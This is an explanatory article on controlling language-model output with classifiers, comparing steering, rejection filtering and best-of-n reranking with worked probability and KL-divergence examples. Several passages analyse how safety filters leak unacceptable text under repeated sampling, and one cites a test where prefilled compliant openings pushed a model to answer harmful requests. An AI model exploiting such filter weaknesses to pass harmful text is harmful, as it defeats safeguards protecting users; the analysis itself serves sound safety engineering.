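# Steering text generation with classifiers, and its relation to rejection filtering

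## Language models, classifiers and the two points at which to intervene

A language model writes text one word at a time, drawing each word at random from probabilities that it recomputes at every step. Some of this text will be unwanted, such as an insult or an answer on the wrong topic. A second program, called a classifier, can score how well text avoids such problems. *Steering* uses the classifier's scores to shift the word probabilities while the model is writing. *Filtering* uses the classifier to score the finished text and withholds the text if the score is too low. Both methods leave the language model unchanged. Under certain conditions they give the same result, but in practice they usually produce different texts and fail in different ways.

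### How a language model writes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. The text so far is called the *prefix*. From the prefix, the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

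Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Sampling means drawing a token according to those probabilities. The program appends it to the prefix, computes new logits and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

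Because softmax exponentiates, adding a constant to a logit multiplies that token's weight. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the logit for "the" doubles its weight, and the four probabilities become roughly 0.33, 0.49, 0.11 and 0.06. The logit for "all" is unchanged, but its probability falls by about a quarter because the total must still be one. Many steering methods work by adding a number to logits in this way, and differ mainly in where the number comes from.

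Ordinary generation settings reshape the probabilities without regard to content. Temperature divides every logit by a constant. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the word "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write this as

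P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In the example, "the" follows "all" with probability 0.77, so the model continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77). Multiplying token probabilities in this way gives the probability of every text the model could write, which also determines the share of its texts that contain an insult. In practice, nobody can calculate that share exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁹⁴ different texts of just twenty tokens, too many to find all the insulting ones and add up their probabilities. However, one can estimate the share by sampling some texts and counting how many contain an insult.

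### Attributes, classifiers and their errors

An *attribute* is a property that a finished text has or lacks. Some attributes are easy to check with a rule, such as whether the text contains a given keyword or keeps to a given length. Liang and colleagues call enforcing such rules hard control. They use the term soft control for attributes such as sentiment, style, topic and safety. Rules are rarely enough to check these, so one needs a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely the text is to have the attribute.

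Suppose the attribute is being free of insults. A classifier might give 0.97 to "Thanks for the tomatoes" and 0.35 to "You park like a blindfolded goat". A *threshold* turns these scores into decisions. The second sentence fails at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.3.

The classifier will make mistakes at any threshold. As in spam detection, a "positive" is a text that the classifier flags as unacceptable. A *false negative* is an unacceptable text that gets through, such as the sneer "What a brave haircut", which contains no rude word. A *false positive* is an acceptable text that the classifier flags. Jurafsky and Martin give the well-known example of toxicity classifiers, which often flag harmless writing in African American English. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

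Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 50 are unacceptable, and a classifier catches 45 of those but wrongly flags 95 good ones. The classifier accepts 860 texts, so its *acceptance rate*, the share of the model's texts that it accepts, is 86%. Five of the 860 are unacceptable, so its *leak rate*, the share of returned texts that are unacceptable, is about 0.6%. These two rates are worth watching. The classifier's accuracy is 90%, but accuracy is close to useless as a guide here, because a program that accepted every text would have an accuracy of 95% and a leak rate of 5%.

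If a perfect classifier existed, the natural target would be the *conditional distribution*. This is the model's distribution over texts after removing every text that lacks the attribute and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities, so one that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

Real control methods tend to disturb those proportions and may also damage the writing, so researchers track quality alongside the attribute. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a scoring model predicts a text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. For "all the", with token probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, perplexity is about 1.7; a text whose every token had probability one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity is usually taken as a sign of fluency, but it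 is a rough measure at best, since dull and repetitive text is also predictable.

*KL divergence* measures how much the controlled distribution q differs from the original distribution p. It is the sum, over all texts x, of q(x) × log(q(x)/p(x)), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Changing a fair coin to land heads 80% of the time gives a KL divergence of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use KL divergence as a stand-in for lost capability. They limit their comparisons to values below 10 because, beyond that point, controlled models show clear signs of overfitting to the score the method is trying to raise.

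### During generation, afterwards, or in the weights

In work on control, the *base model* is the model one wants to control. It can be any model whose weights stay frozen, including a chat model that has been through several rounds of safety training, although textbooks often reserve the term for a model that has only had its initial training on web text.

Steering changes the base model's next-token probabilities to favour the attribute. The *control strength* sets the weight given to the classifier relative to the base model; at zero, the base model's probabilities are unchanged. Researchers also use "steering" for a different technique, which adds fixed vectors to a model's internal activations and needs no classifier during generation. There are two main ways to act on finished texts. *Rejection filtering* generates complete texts until the classifier accepts one. *Reranking*, or best-of-n,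 generates *n* complete texts and returns the one with the highest score, even if that score is low.

The alternative to all of these is to change the model. Mudgal and colleagues divide the field into "generator improvement", which updates the weights, and "inference-time add-ons", which leave them frozen. A retrained model needs no classifier at run time, so generating text takes no more compute than before. But it is less flexible, because anyone who wants a different attribute, or a little less of the same one, has to train it again. With an add-on, they can swap the classifier or lower the control strength for each request. Developers can also combine retraining with an add-on.

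The methods differ considerably in how much access to the model they require. Token-level methods typically need the model's logits or next-token probabilities, according to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation algorithms by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024). Some steering methods also need the model's internal activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has all of this. Access to a closed model, which can be reached only through an app or a programming interface, depends on what the provider exposes. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) considers it reasonable to assume that the logits of the few most likely tokens are available, but acknowledges that some providers restrict their interfaces for safety reasons.

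Steering also requires judging whether a text will have an attribute before the text is finished. "The quickest way to kill" might continue with "time in an airport" or with something harmful. A classifier trained only on complete texts can misjudge such fragments. *GenARM* (2024), a paper on guiding chat models, criticizes an earlier method, ARGS, for scoring incomplete answers with a model built for complete ones. Steering therefore needs a *future predictor*, a model that estimates from the prefix alone how likely the finished text is to have the attribute. Papers also call it a prefix scorer or a value function.

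A filter needs only the text and the power to withhold it, so a company can filter a model that it rents. That power is sometimes missing. Someone running open weights at home can leave out both the filter and the steering, and a service that displays words as the model produces them has already shown the text by the time a whole-text filter can check it. Mudgal and colleagues point out that reranking also requires waiting, because all the candidates must be complete before the system can choose one. They think users would not tolerate this for something as long as an essay.

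### A two-word example

A very small model is enough to compare these operations exactly. It writes a first word, A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then an ending, either safe or unsafe. The ending is safe with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The attribute is a safe ending. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each text.

| First word | Ending | Calculation | Probability |
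|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A | unsafe | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | safe | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | unsafe | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |

Either first word, A or B, can lead to safe or unsafe text, so a method that acts at the first word can only use the probability of each outcome.

### From keyword lists to reward models

The early form of steering was weighted decoding, which Ghazvininejad and colleagues applied in 2017. The program adds a bonus to the score of each candidate word that has some chosen feature, such as being on a list of topic words. This check barely counts as a classifier, and it doesn't predict how the text will continue. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), a study of chatbots, points out that the method only works for attributes that can be defined word by word. This limitation is tolerable for topics, because a list of words about space will steer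 a text towards space, but it rules out attributes such as politeness, which no list of words can produce.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), usually called PPLM, tested a baseline on OpenAI's GPT-2 that multiplied the probability of every word on a list by eleven before rescaling. PPLM's own method used gradients from an attribute model, which could be a small classifier, to adjust GPT-2's internal activations as it generated text. CTRL, also from 2019, built control into training instead. It learned from texts that began with labels such as "Horror" or "Reviews", so a user could ask for a kind of text by typing its label, but this required training a large model from scratch.

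By 2021, several designs could steer a frozen model with less computation. FUDGE trained a predictor on prefixes, while GeDi and DExperts replaced PPLM's classifier with language models specialised in wanted and unwanted text. The boundaries between these designs were never very firm. Liang and colleagues put FUDGE under classifier guidance, whereas *Beyond Tokens*, a later survey of the same field by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists it under heuristics and puts DExperts in a separate family of methods that contrast two models.

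As work moved from base models to chat models, *reward models* took over the classifier's role. A reward model is typically a scorer trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward is a graded number and an attribute is a yes or no, but one can be converted into the other. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, use the logarithm of the probability that a response counts as safe as an example of a reward. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) scores each of the *k* most probable next tokens, multiplies the scores by a control strength and adds them to the logits. This is the softmax addition described above, with a neural network supplying the number. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used to train chat models, already produces a value function as a by-product, and *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses it in a search over possible continuations.

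Later work has mostly been about what the future predictor should predict and how to do so efficiently. Mudgal and colleagues train theirs to estimate the average reward if the base model continues from the prefix. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains for the reward of the best text that could still follow, which is more optimistic and can rank prefixes differently. Every method that selects among samples depends on the base model producing a good candidate. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) addresses this limit by using the reward model's gradients to insert a few nudging tokens into the text. PPLM also used gradients, but applied them throughout the text rather than at a few positions.

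## Rejection filtering: sampling until a classifier accepts

Rejection filtering, the simplest of the control methods, draws complete texts from the base model until the classifier accepts one. With a perfect classifier, this produces the conditional distribution exactly, which steering rarely does. However, the rejected draws are wasted computation, and drawing more samples also carries a risk when the classifier is imperfect.

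### Why the result is an exact sample

Write p(x) for the probability that the base model gives to text x in reply to some prompt. Write Z for the acceptance rate on that prompt, which is the total probability of all the texts that the classifier accepts. For an accepted text x to come out on the third draw, the first two draws must fail and the third must be x, which has probability (1 − Z)² × p(x). Adding up every draw on which x could come out gives

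p(x) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) / Z,

because the series in brackets sums to 1/Z. A rejected text never comes out at all. So the filter's distribution, q, is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance.

Filtering divides the probability of every accepted text by the same Z, so their relative probabilities don't change. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) infer from this, in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, that filtering doesn't distort the model's knowledge, at least among the texts that pass.

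The proof assumes independent draws, a fixed classifier and a Z above zero. Greedy decoding violates independence because it picks the most probable token at every step, so every draw repeats the first. The proof still holds if the program draws candidates in batches to save time, as long as it returns the first accepted text in the batch, or a random accepted one, rather than the one with the highest score.

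In the two-word example, the accepted texts are "A, safe" with probability 0.45 and "B, safe" with probability 0.05. These sum to 0.5, so filtering doubles them to 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the first word is A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the classifier evaluated only the endings.

### The price in draws and in KL divergence

Let D be the expected number of draws. The program always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − Z it rejects that draw and starts over, so D = 1 + (1 − Z)D, which gives D = 1/Z. The two-word example takes two draws on average. The earlier example, where the classifier accepts 86% of draws, would take only 1.16.

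The KL divergence from the base model follows just as quickly. For every text that the filter can return, q(x)/p(x) equals 1/Z. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio under q, and since the ratio is always the same, the average is simply

KL(q‖p) = log(1/Z) = −log Z.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and in the two-word example it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The divergence is thus the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Halving the acceptance rate doubles the expected draws and adds 0.693 nats. A divergence of 10 nats, a very large shift, corresponds to about 22,000 draws per text.

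It might seem that some cleverer system could satisfy the classifier every time while staying closer to the base model. Kim and colleagues give a short proof that none can. Take any distribution r that returns only accepted texts. For each of those texts, r(x)/p(x) is r(x)/q(x) multiplied by 1/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging under r gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/Z).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So r's divergence from the base model is at least log(1/Z), and equals log(1/Z) only if r is the filter's own distribution. For example, a system that always writes "A, safe" in the two-word example also passes every time. Its divergence is ln(1/0.45), or 0.799 nats, which is 0.105 nats more than the filter's because it never writes "B, safe". This minimum applies only to systems that pass every time, and a system that is allowed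 to fail occasionally can stay closer to the base model than the filter does.

Even the smallest change to the model's distribution that satisfies the classifier is very large when the attribute is rare. Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and accepted only those containing the string "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.07 nats. They also gave gloomy openings to a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories, and one story in 200 passed when they accepted a continuation only if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positivity.

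These are averages, and individual requests vary widely. At one acceptance in 435, one request in twenty will need more than 1,300 draws. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) suggests that this is partly why the method has received little attention as a way of answering users, although developers routinely use it to make training data. An operator can control the computing budget only through the classifier's threshold, and the draws are hard to run in parallel when nobody knows how many a request will need.

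Longer texts are less likely to be accepted. Suppose each sentence of a fifty-sentence essay has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The whole essay then passes only 7.7% of the time, so the program writes an average of thirteen essays for each one it accepts. Requiring several attributes at once also lowers the acceptance rate. If three independent attributes each have an acceptance rate of 0.1, the combined rate is 0.001. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of candidates needed by training a second model to propose ones more likely to be accepted, but the sampling is then no longer exact.

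### When the classifier accepts nothing

If Z is zero, the loop never ends, so the system needs a cap on the number of draws. The chance that all N draws are rejected is (1 − Z)ᴺ. With a cap of ten draws, one request in a thousand fails when Z is 0.5, about a third fail when Z is 0.1, and 98% fail in the "amazing" experiment.

The cap doesn't change the distribution of accepted texts, because it only cuts off the sum in the exactness proof after N terms, which reduces the probability of every accepted text by the same fraction. If all N samples are rejected, the system can show a refusal message or an empty answer. Users then still see only text the classifier accepted, but their request goes unanswered. Alternatively, the system can return the best of the rejected texts. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a similar fallback for a method that filters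 each token rather than each finished text. The program takes the first candidate token that passes or, if all the candidates fail, the one with the highest score. In the second case, generation continues with a token the classifier rejected.

Some systems draw only one sample. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a classifier named Jev first scores the user's prompt. If the score is intermediate, the language model writes one answer, and the system either releases or blocks it. The model used greedy decoding, so a second draw would have produced the same answer.

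The harm of rejecting every sample depends on how an empty answer compares with a bad one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied a program that repairs software, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per problem, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was no other attempt to use. His planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. In these figures, an empty answer counts as a failure, just like a wrong repair. But when the concern is dangerous answers, the filter's purpose is often to withhold them.

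Refusals can also come from the base model, and a safety classifier will usually accept them. Suppose the model refuses some dangerous request one time in a hundred and otherwise complies. A perfect filter would then return only refusals, each after a hundred draws on average. This matches the conditional distribution, but returning a prewritten refusal would take much less computation.

### What gets past an imperfect classifier

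The results so far describe the texts that the classifier accepts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier misjudges the real requirement, a system's text can be undesirable even when the classifier accepts all of it.

Three numbers determine how often that happens on a given prompt. Let u be the share of the base model's texts that are unacceptable. Let m be the classifier's false-negative rate, the share of unacceptable texts that it accepts, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that it rejects. A draw is unacceptable and passes with probability um. It is acceptable and passes with probability (1 − u)(1 − f). The leak rate is the first as a share of both:

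leak rate = um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

The denominator is the acceptance rate Z, so the same numbers also give the average number of samples needed per accepted output, 1/Z. With u = 0.05 and both error rates at 0.1, the formula gives the 0.6% in the earlier example. Dorner and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers. Papers on checking answers usually label an accepted answer "positive", which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative relative to the usage here.

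The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, because filtering multiplies the odds that a text is unacceptable by m/(1 − f). For a fairly good classifier with m = 0.02 and f = 0.1, that factor is 1/45. This is enough if the odds start at even, since only about 2% of accepted texts are then unacceptable, but not if they start at 99 to 1, since about 69% still are.

| Unacceptable share of the base model's texts (u) | Average draws | Leak rate |
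|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 35 | 69% |
| 0.999 | 48 | 96% |

The classifier is equally accurate on good and bad texts in every row, and only the share of good texts changes. On hard prompts, resampling mostly selects the classifier's mistakes. When 99% of the base model's answers to a prompt are unacceptable, the program keeps drawing until one passes, and wrongly accepted answers outnumber good ones by more than two to one.

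Allowing more draws raises the chance that the user receives an unacceptable text. At u = 0.99, that chance is 2% with a single draw, which usually returns nothing. It rises to 17% with up to ten draws and 69% with no limit. The leak rate among returned texts is 69% in all three cases, but a system that gives up early returns far fewer texts. An operator who reports only the leak rate would miss this effect, as would one who tested the classifier on single texts and then put it in a loop.

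Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same effect in programming. They had several models write 200 solutions to each problem in a standard set, used the set's original tests as the classifier, and checked the accepted solutions with a much larger collection of tests. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each draw was independent of the ones before. This happened because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard problems, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

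They then gave each correct solution a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty, and giving up a value of 0. When the penalty was 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if compute was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The size of the effect varied between models for reasons the researchers could not identify, with wrong acceptances rising steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Tests for code also differ from safety classifiers, so the figure of five attempts shouldn't be applied to safety classifiers. The mechanism should still apply, because it requires only that some prompts are harder than others and that the classifier sometimes accepts bad text.

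### Why averages hide the problem

Suppose that 99% of prompts are easy, with u = 0.01, and 1% are hard, with u = 0.99. These proportions are invented but not outlandish. The base model's average share of unacceptable texts is then just under 2%. Putting that average into the formula gives a leak rate of 0.04%, but the real rate, with unlimited draws, is 0.7%, about sixteen times higher. The hard prompts account for 97% of the leaks. Averaging over prompts before applying the formula therefore underestimates the leak rate.

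The error rates also vary with the base model. Iyengar found that the original tests in a programming benchmark accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. So m depends on more than the classifier, and an operator who upgrades the base model has to measure it again. For classifiers that give scores, resetting the threshold may be an easy way to fix part of the problem. Under 16 of 19 reward models, a larger share of wrong answers passed a fixed threshold when they came from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one, but this pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each model.

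### Stricter thresholds and second opinions

A better classifier would lower the leak rate, but it might have to be much better. To bring the leak rate down to 1% when u is 0.99, the filter has to divide the odds by about 9,800 instead of 45. With f still at 0.1, the classifier can accept no more than about one in 11,000 unacceptable texts.

A stricter threshold lowers the leak rate only if it removes a larger share of the bad texts that still pass than of the good ones. Dorner and colleagues show that as the threshold tightens and the number of draws grows, the leak rate approaches a limit. This limit depends on the fraction of good texts that pass at the strictest settings, divided by the fraction of bad texts that do. If an acceptable text is 200 times as likely as an unacceptable one to earn a near-perfect score, the leak rate at u = 0.99 can't go below 33%, however many draws the operator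 makes. If some threshold excludes every bad text while still passing some good ones, the leak rate falls to zero with a finite average number of draws per accepted text.

They also prove that one can't tell from results at lenient thresholds which of these cases applies. Two classifiers can perform identically while they reject little, but as the threshold tightens, one stops improving while the other keeps improving until it is perfect. In their experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, classifiers that performed alike with few draws performed differently with many. An operator therefore has to test a filter at its strictest threshold to know how it behaves there.

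Adding a second classifier would help greatly if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two independent classifiers with m = 0.02 would both accept only one bad text in 2,500. Iyengar tested a version of this idea with eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and left the share of accepted answers that were correct about the same. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The benefit of additional judgements therefore has to be measured for each task.

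### Growing stricter after each rejection

The number of texts the loop has already rejected is another source of information, and it takes no extra computation to obtain. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed this out in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), while his team was building a filter to stop a fiction-writing model from describing injuries. If the classifier rejects the first 99 continuations and accepts the hundredth, he wrote, there is perhaps an unusually high chance that it is wrong about the hundredth. He proposed making the classifier more conservative as the number of rejections grows.

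In the mixture of easy and hard prompts, three or four rejections in a row are enough to justify suspicion of the next accepted text. Before any draw, the chance that a prompt is hard is 1%. An easy prompt produces a rejection about 11% of the time and a hard one 97% of the time, so after three straight rejections the chance that the prompt is hard is 88%. A text accepted on the first draw is unacceptable 0.04% of the time, compared with 13% on the fourth draw and 65% on the sixth.

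Shlegeris was describing work in progress and reported no test of the remedy. He came to it through a more general argument that any clue researchers can use to find texts a classifier is likely to misjudge could also help the deployed system avoid accepting them. The number of rejections is an unusually easy clue to obtain, since the program only has to count them.

Using the count makes the filter inexact. Under a rising threshold, a text with a middling score can be accepted on the first draw but not on the tenth, so the filter favours high-scoring texts more than the conditional distribution does. A rising threshold also has the same limits as a strict one, because if the classifier gives its highest scores to some bad texts, the filter will still eventually accept them. A low cap on the number of draws is a cruder version of the same idea and needs no threshold tuning. In the mixture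 above, stopping after three draws would leave about one easy prompt in 800 unanswered and cut the chance that a hard prompt yields an unacceptable text from 69% to 6%.

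## Reranking: keeping the best of several samples

Reranking, or best-of-*n*, always draws *n* samples and returns the highest-scoring one, even when all *n* are bad. The number of samples a rejection filter draws varies from request to request, and if that number is capped, the filter may return nothing.

In the two-word example, half of the base model's texts end safely. Best-of-*n* returns an unsafe text only when all *n* draws are unsafe, which happens 25% of the time for best-of-2 and about 6% for best-of-4. A filter capped at four draws also fails when all four are unsafe, but the user then sees a refusal instead of an unsafe text. The filter needs 1.9 draws on average, instead of four. Best-of-*n*, however, is easy to run in parallel. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of *n* between 4 and 128, and note that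 the waiting time hardly depends on *n* as long as the hardware can hold all the texts at once.

Best-of-n always returns an answer, which is a drawback for safety. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tested best-of-64 on harmful requests where the attacker had already written the opening words of a compliant answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 54.0% of them on its own and 34.3% with best-of-64. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 65.9%. If every request had a 54% chance of a harmful answer on each draw, 64 harmful answers in a row would essentially never happen. So either some requests produced harmful answers nearly every time, or the reward model scored harmful answers above harmless ones. The averages don't show which explanation is right, but withholding the top-scoring answer when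 its score falls below a threshold would help only with the first.

### How reranking changes the distribution

With a yes/no classifier and ties broken at random, best-of-n doesn't change the relative proportions of acceptable texts. Best-of-2 returns "A, safe" 67.5% of the time and "B, safe" 7.5% of the time, the same nine-to-one ratio as without reranking.

With graded scores, best-of-n changes the relative probabilities of texts. Let Q be the share of the base model's texts that score lower than a given text. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that if no two texts share a score, best-of-n multiplies the text's probability by n × Qⁿ⁻¹. The factor n appears because the text could come up on any of the n draws, and Qⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Under best-of-4, a text at the 90th percentile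 becomes 2.9 times as likely, while the median text becomes half as likely.

Reranking *n* samples can make a text at most *n* times as likely, so it can do little for rare attributes. In the earlier experiment where one text in 435 contained "amazing", best-of-64 would return such a text only 14% of the time. Raising *n* helps, but it also raises the chance of picking a text that the scorer overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as the method's main weakness.

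### The KL bound

Papers often give the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the percentiles. The divergence is the average of log(n × Qⁿ⁻¹) over the texts that best-of-n returns, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log Q. For a random text from the base model, Q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the text with the highest of n such values, and the average logarithm of that highest value is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

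Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper bound on how far the distribution moves. The derivation assumes that one draw always outscores the others. When the same text comes up twice, or two texts tie, choosing between them changes nothing, so the distribution moves less than the formula implies.

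Their illustration is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, which gives the same numbers as the two-word example. Best-of-2 raises the probability of the good output from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers that of the bad one to 0.25. The true divergence is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or 0.131 nats, while the formula gives ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats.

| Draws (n) | Unsafe texts returned | True KL divergence | Formula |
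|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 64 | almost none | 0.693 | 3.175 |

As *n* grows, best-of-n approaches the filter, so its true divergence levels off at the filter's divergence, 0.693. The formula's value keeps growing with log n.

The formula is usually accurate for long answers with a graded score. Beirami and colleagues show that if all scores differ and no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, and any particular long answer typically has a very small probability. The formula is much less accurate for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same few answers. With a yes/no classifier, it is inaccurate for any prompt once *n* is large, because so many texts tie. The error always has the same sign, so studies that relied on the formula,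 including the one by Mudgal and colleagues, made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with rejection filtering by *win rate*, the chance that a controlled text outscores a fresh text from the base model. Best-of-n has a higher win rate than filtering at the same divergence, but a lower one for the same amount of computation. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, because the best of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be any of them. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time, at a divergence of 0.636 nats. A filter with the same divergence accepts the top 53% of texts and wins 74% of the time. A filter that uses four draws on average accepts the top quarter and wins 87.5% of the time, but its divergence is 1.386 nats.

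This is consistent with the earlier proof that no system that always passes can stay closer to the base model than the filter. The win rate counts a higher score as a win even when both texts would pass, but the higher score is no improvement if the attribute really is yes or no.

A program can also combine the two stopping rules. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each draw as paying to open a box with an unknown prize inside. The program uses the scores so far to learn when another draw is no longer worthwhile. On two sets of chat prompts, this method matched the performance of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer draws on average.

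### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n has one control, the number of draws *n*, and always keeps the highest-scoring text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control, λ. The program still draws *n* texts, but then picks one at random, weighting each text by e^(r/λ), where r is its score. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, the weights are nearly equal, so the result is close to a single draw from the base model.

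As *n* grows with λ fixed, the output approaches the *tilted distribution*, in which each text's probability is proportional to p(x) × e^(r(x)/λ). This distribution has the highest average score of any with the same KL divergence from the base model. For yes/no attributes, though, it differs from the conditional distribution. Suppose that in the two-word example a safe text has nine times the weight of an unsafe one. Soft best-of-2 then returns a safe text 70% of the time, and soft best-of-4 83% of the time. With more draws the rate approaches 90%, but it can't go higher unless the operator also lowers λ.

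A smaller λ requires more draws to get close to the target. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the tilted distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. In the nine-to-one example, this bound is 1.8/n, so a hundred draws bring it below 0.02. At λ = 0.1, the bound is about 5,500/n, which is too loose to be useful until n reaches the tens of thousands.

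Two later papers reduce the computation needed for each draw. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) uses a small draft model to write the candidates, then multiplies each candidate's weight by the large model's probability for the text divided by the draft model's. The large model only has to evaluate the texts, which it can do all at once. But a text that the draft model would never write can't appear, even if the large model gives it a high probability. The error bound quoted in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) therefore grows as the two models diverge.

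### Dropping weak candidates early

Choosing among whole texts becomes less efficient as the texts get longer. Suppose an essay has twenty sentences, each independently good half the time. The best of four essays will have about twelve good sentences. Drawing four versions of each sentence and keeping the best would generate the same amount of text but yield about nineteen good sentences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a general model of this kind, but stresses that real sentences are not independent and real scores don't just add up. Choosing piece by piece also requires a scorer that can judge unfinished text.

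Speculative rejection, a method by Sun and colleagues, makes limited use of scores for partial texts. It starts with far more candidates than the graphics processor (GPU) could hold at full length, since short texts take little memory. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the partial texts, and the program drops a fixed fraction of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. It then extends the rest until memory fills up again, and repeats the process. Finally, it returns the finished text with the highest score.

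Dropping weak candidates early works only if early scores predict final ones. For a prompt asking how to steal from a bank account, Sun and colleagues compare an answer that opens with a refusal and one that begins to explain how hackers work. The refusal's score rose from 2.92 partway through to 8.19 at the end, and the other answer's rose from −1.88 to −0.50. In another example with 1,000 answers, dropping every answer that scored lower at the 256th token than the eventual winner did would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That cutoff is known only in hindsight, so the figure shows the potential saving rather than what the method achieves. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured the correlation between partial and final scores on 50 chat prompts and found that it rose steadily as the text grew, so dropping candidates very early is riskier.

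Using speculative rejection on one GPU, Sun and colleagues reached reward scores that would have required 16 to 32 GPUs with best-of-n. The gain was smaller for a chat-tuned Llama model, whose short answers left less time for rejection. Higher reward didn't always mean better answers. GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's answers with those from best-of-120. On average, speculative rejection won 66% of these comparisons and best-of-3840 won 63%, but with Mistral-7B as the base model, speculative rejection won 69% and best-of-3840 won 76%.

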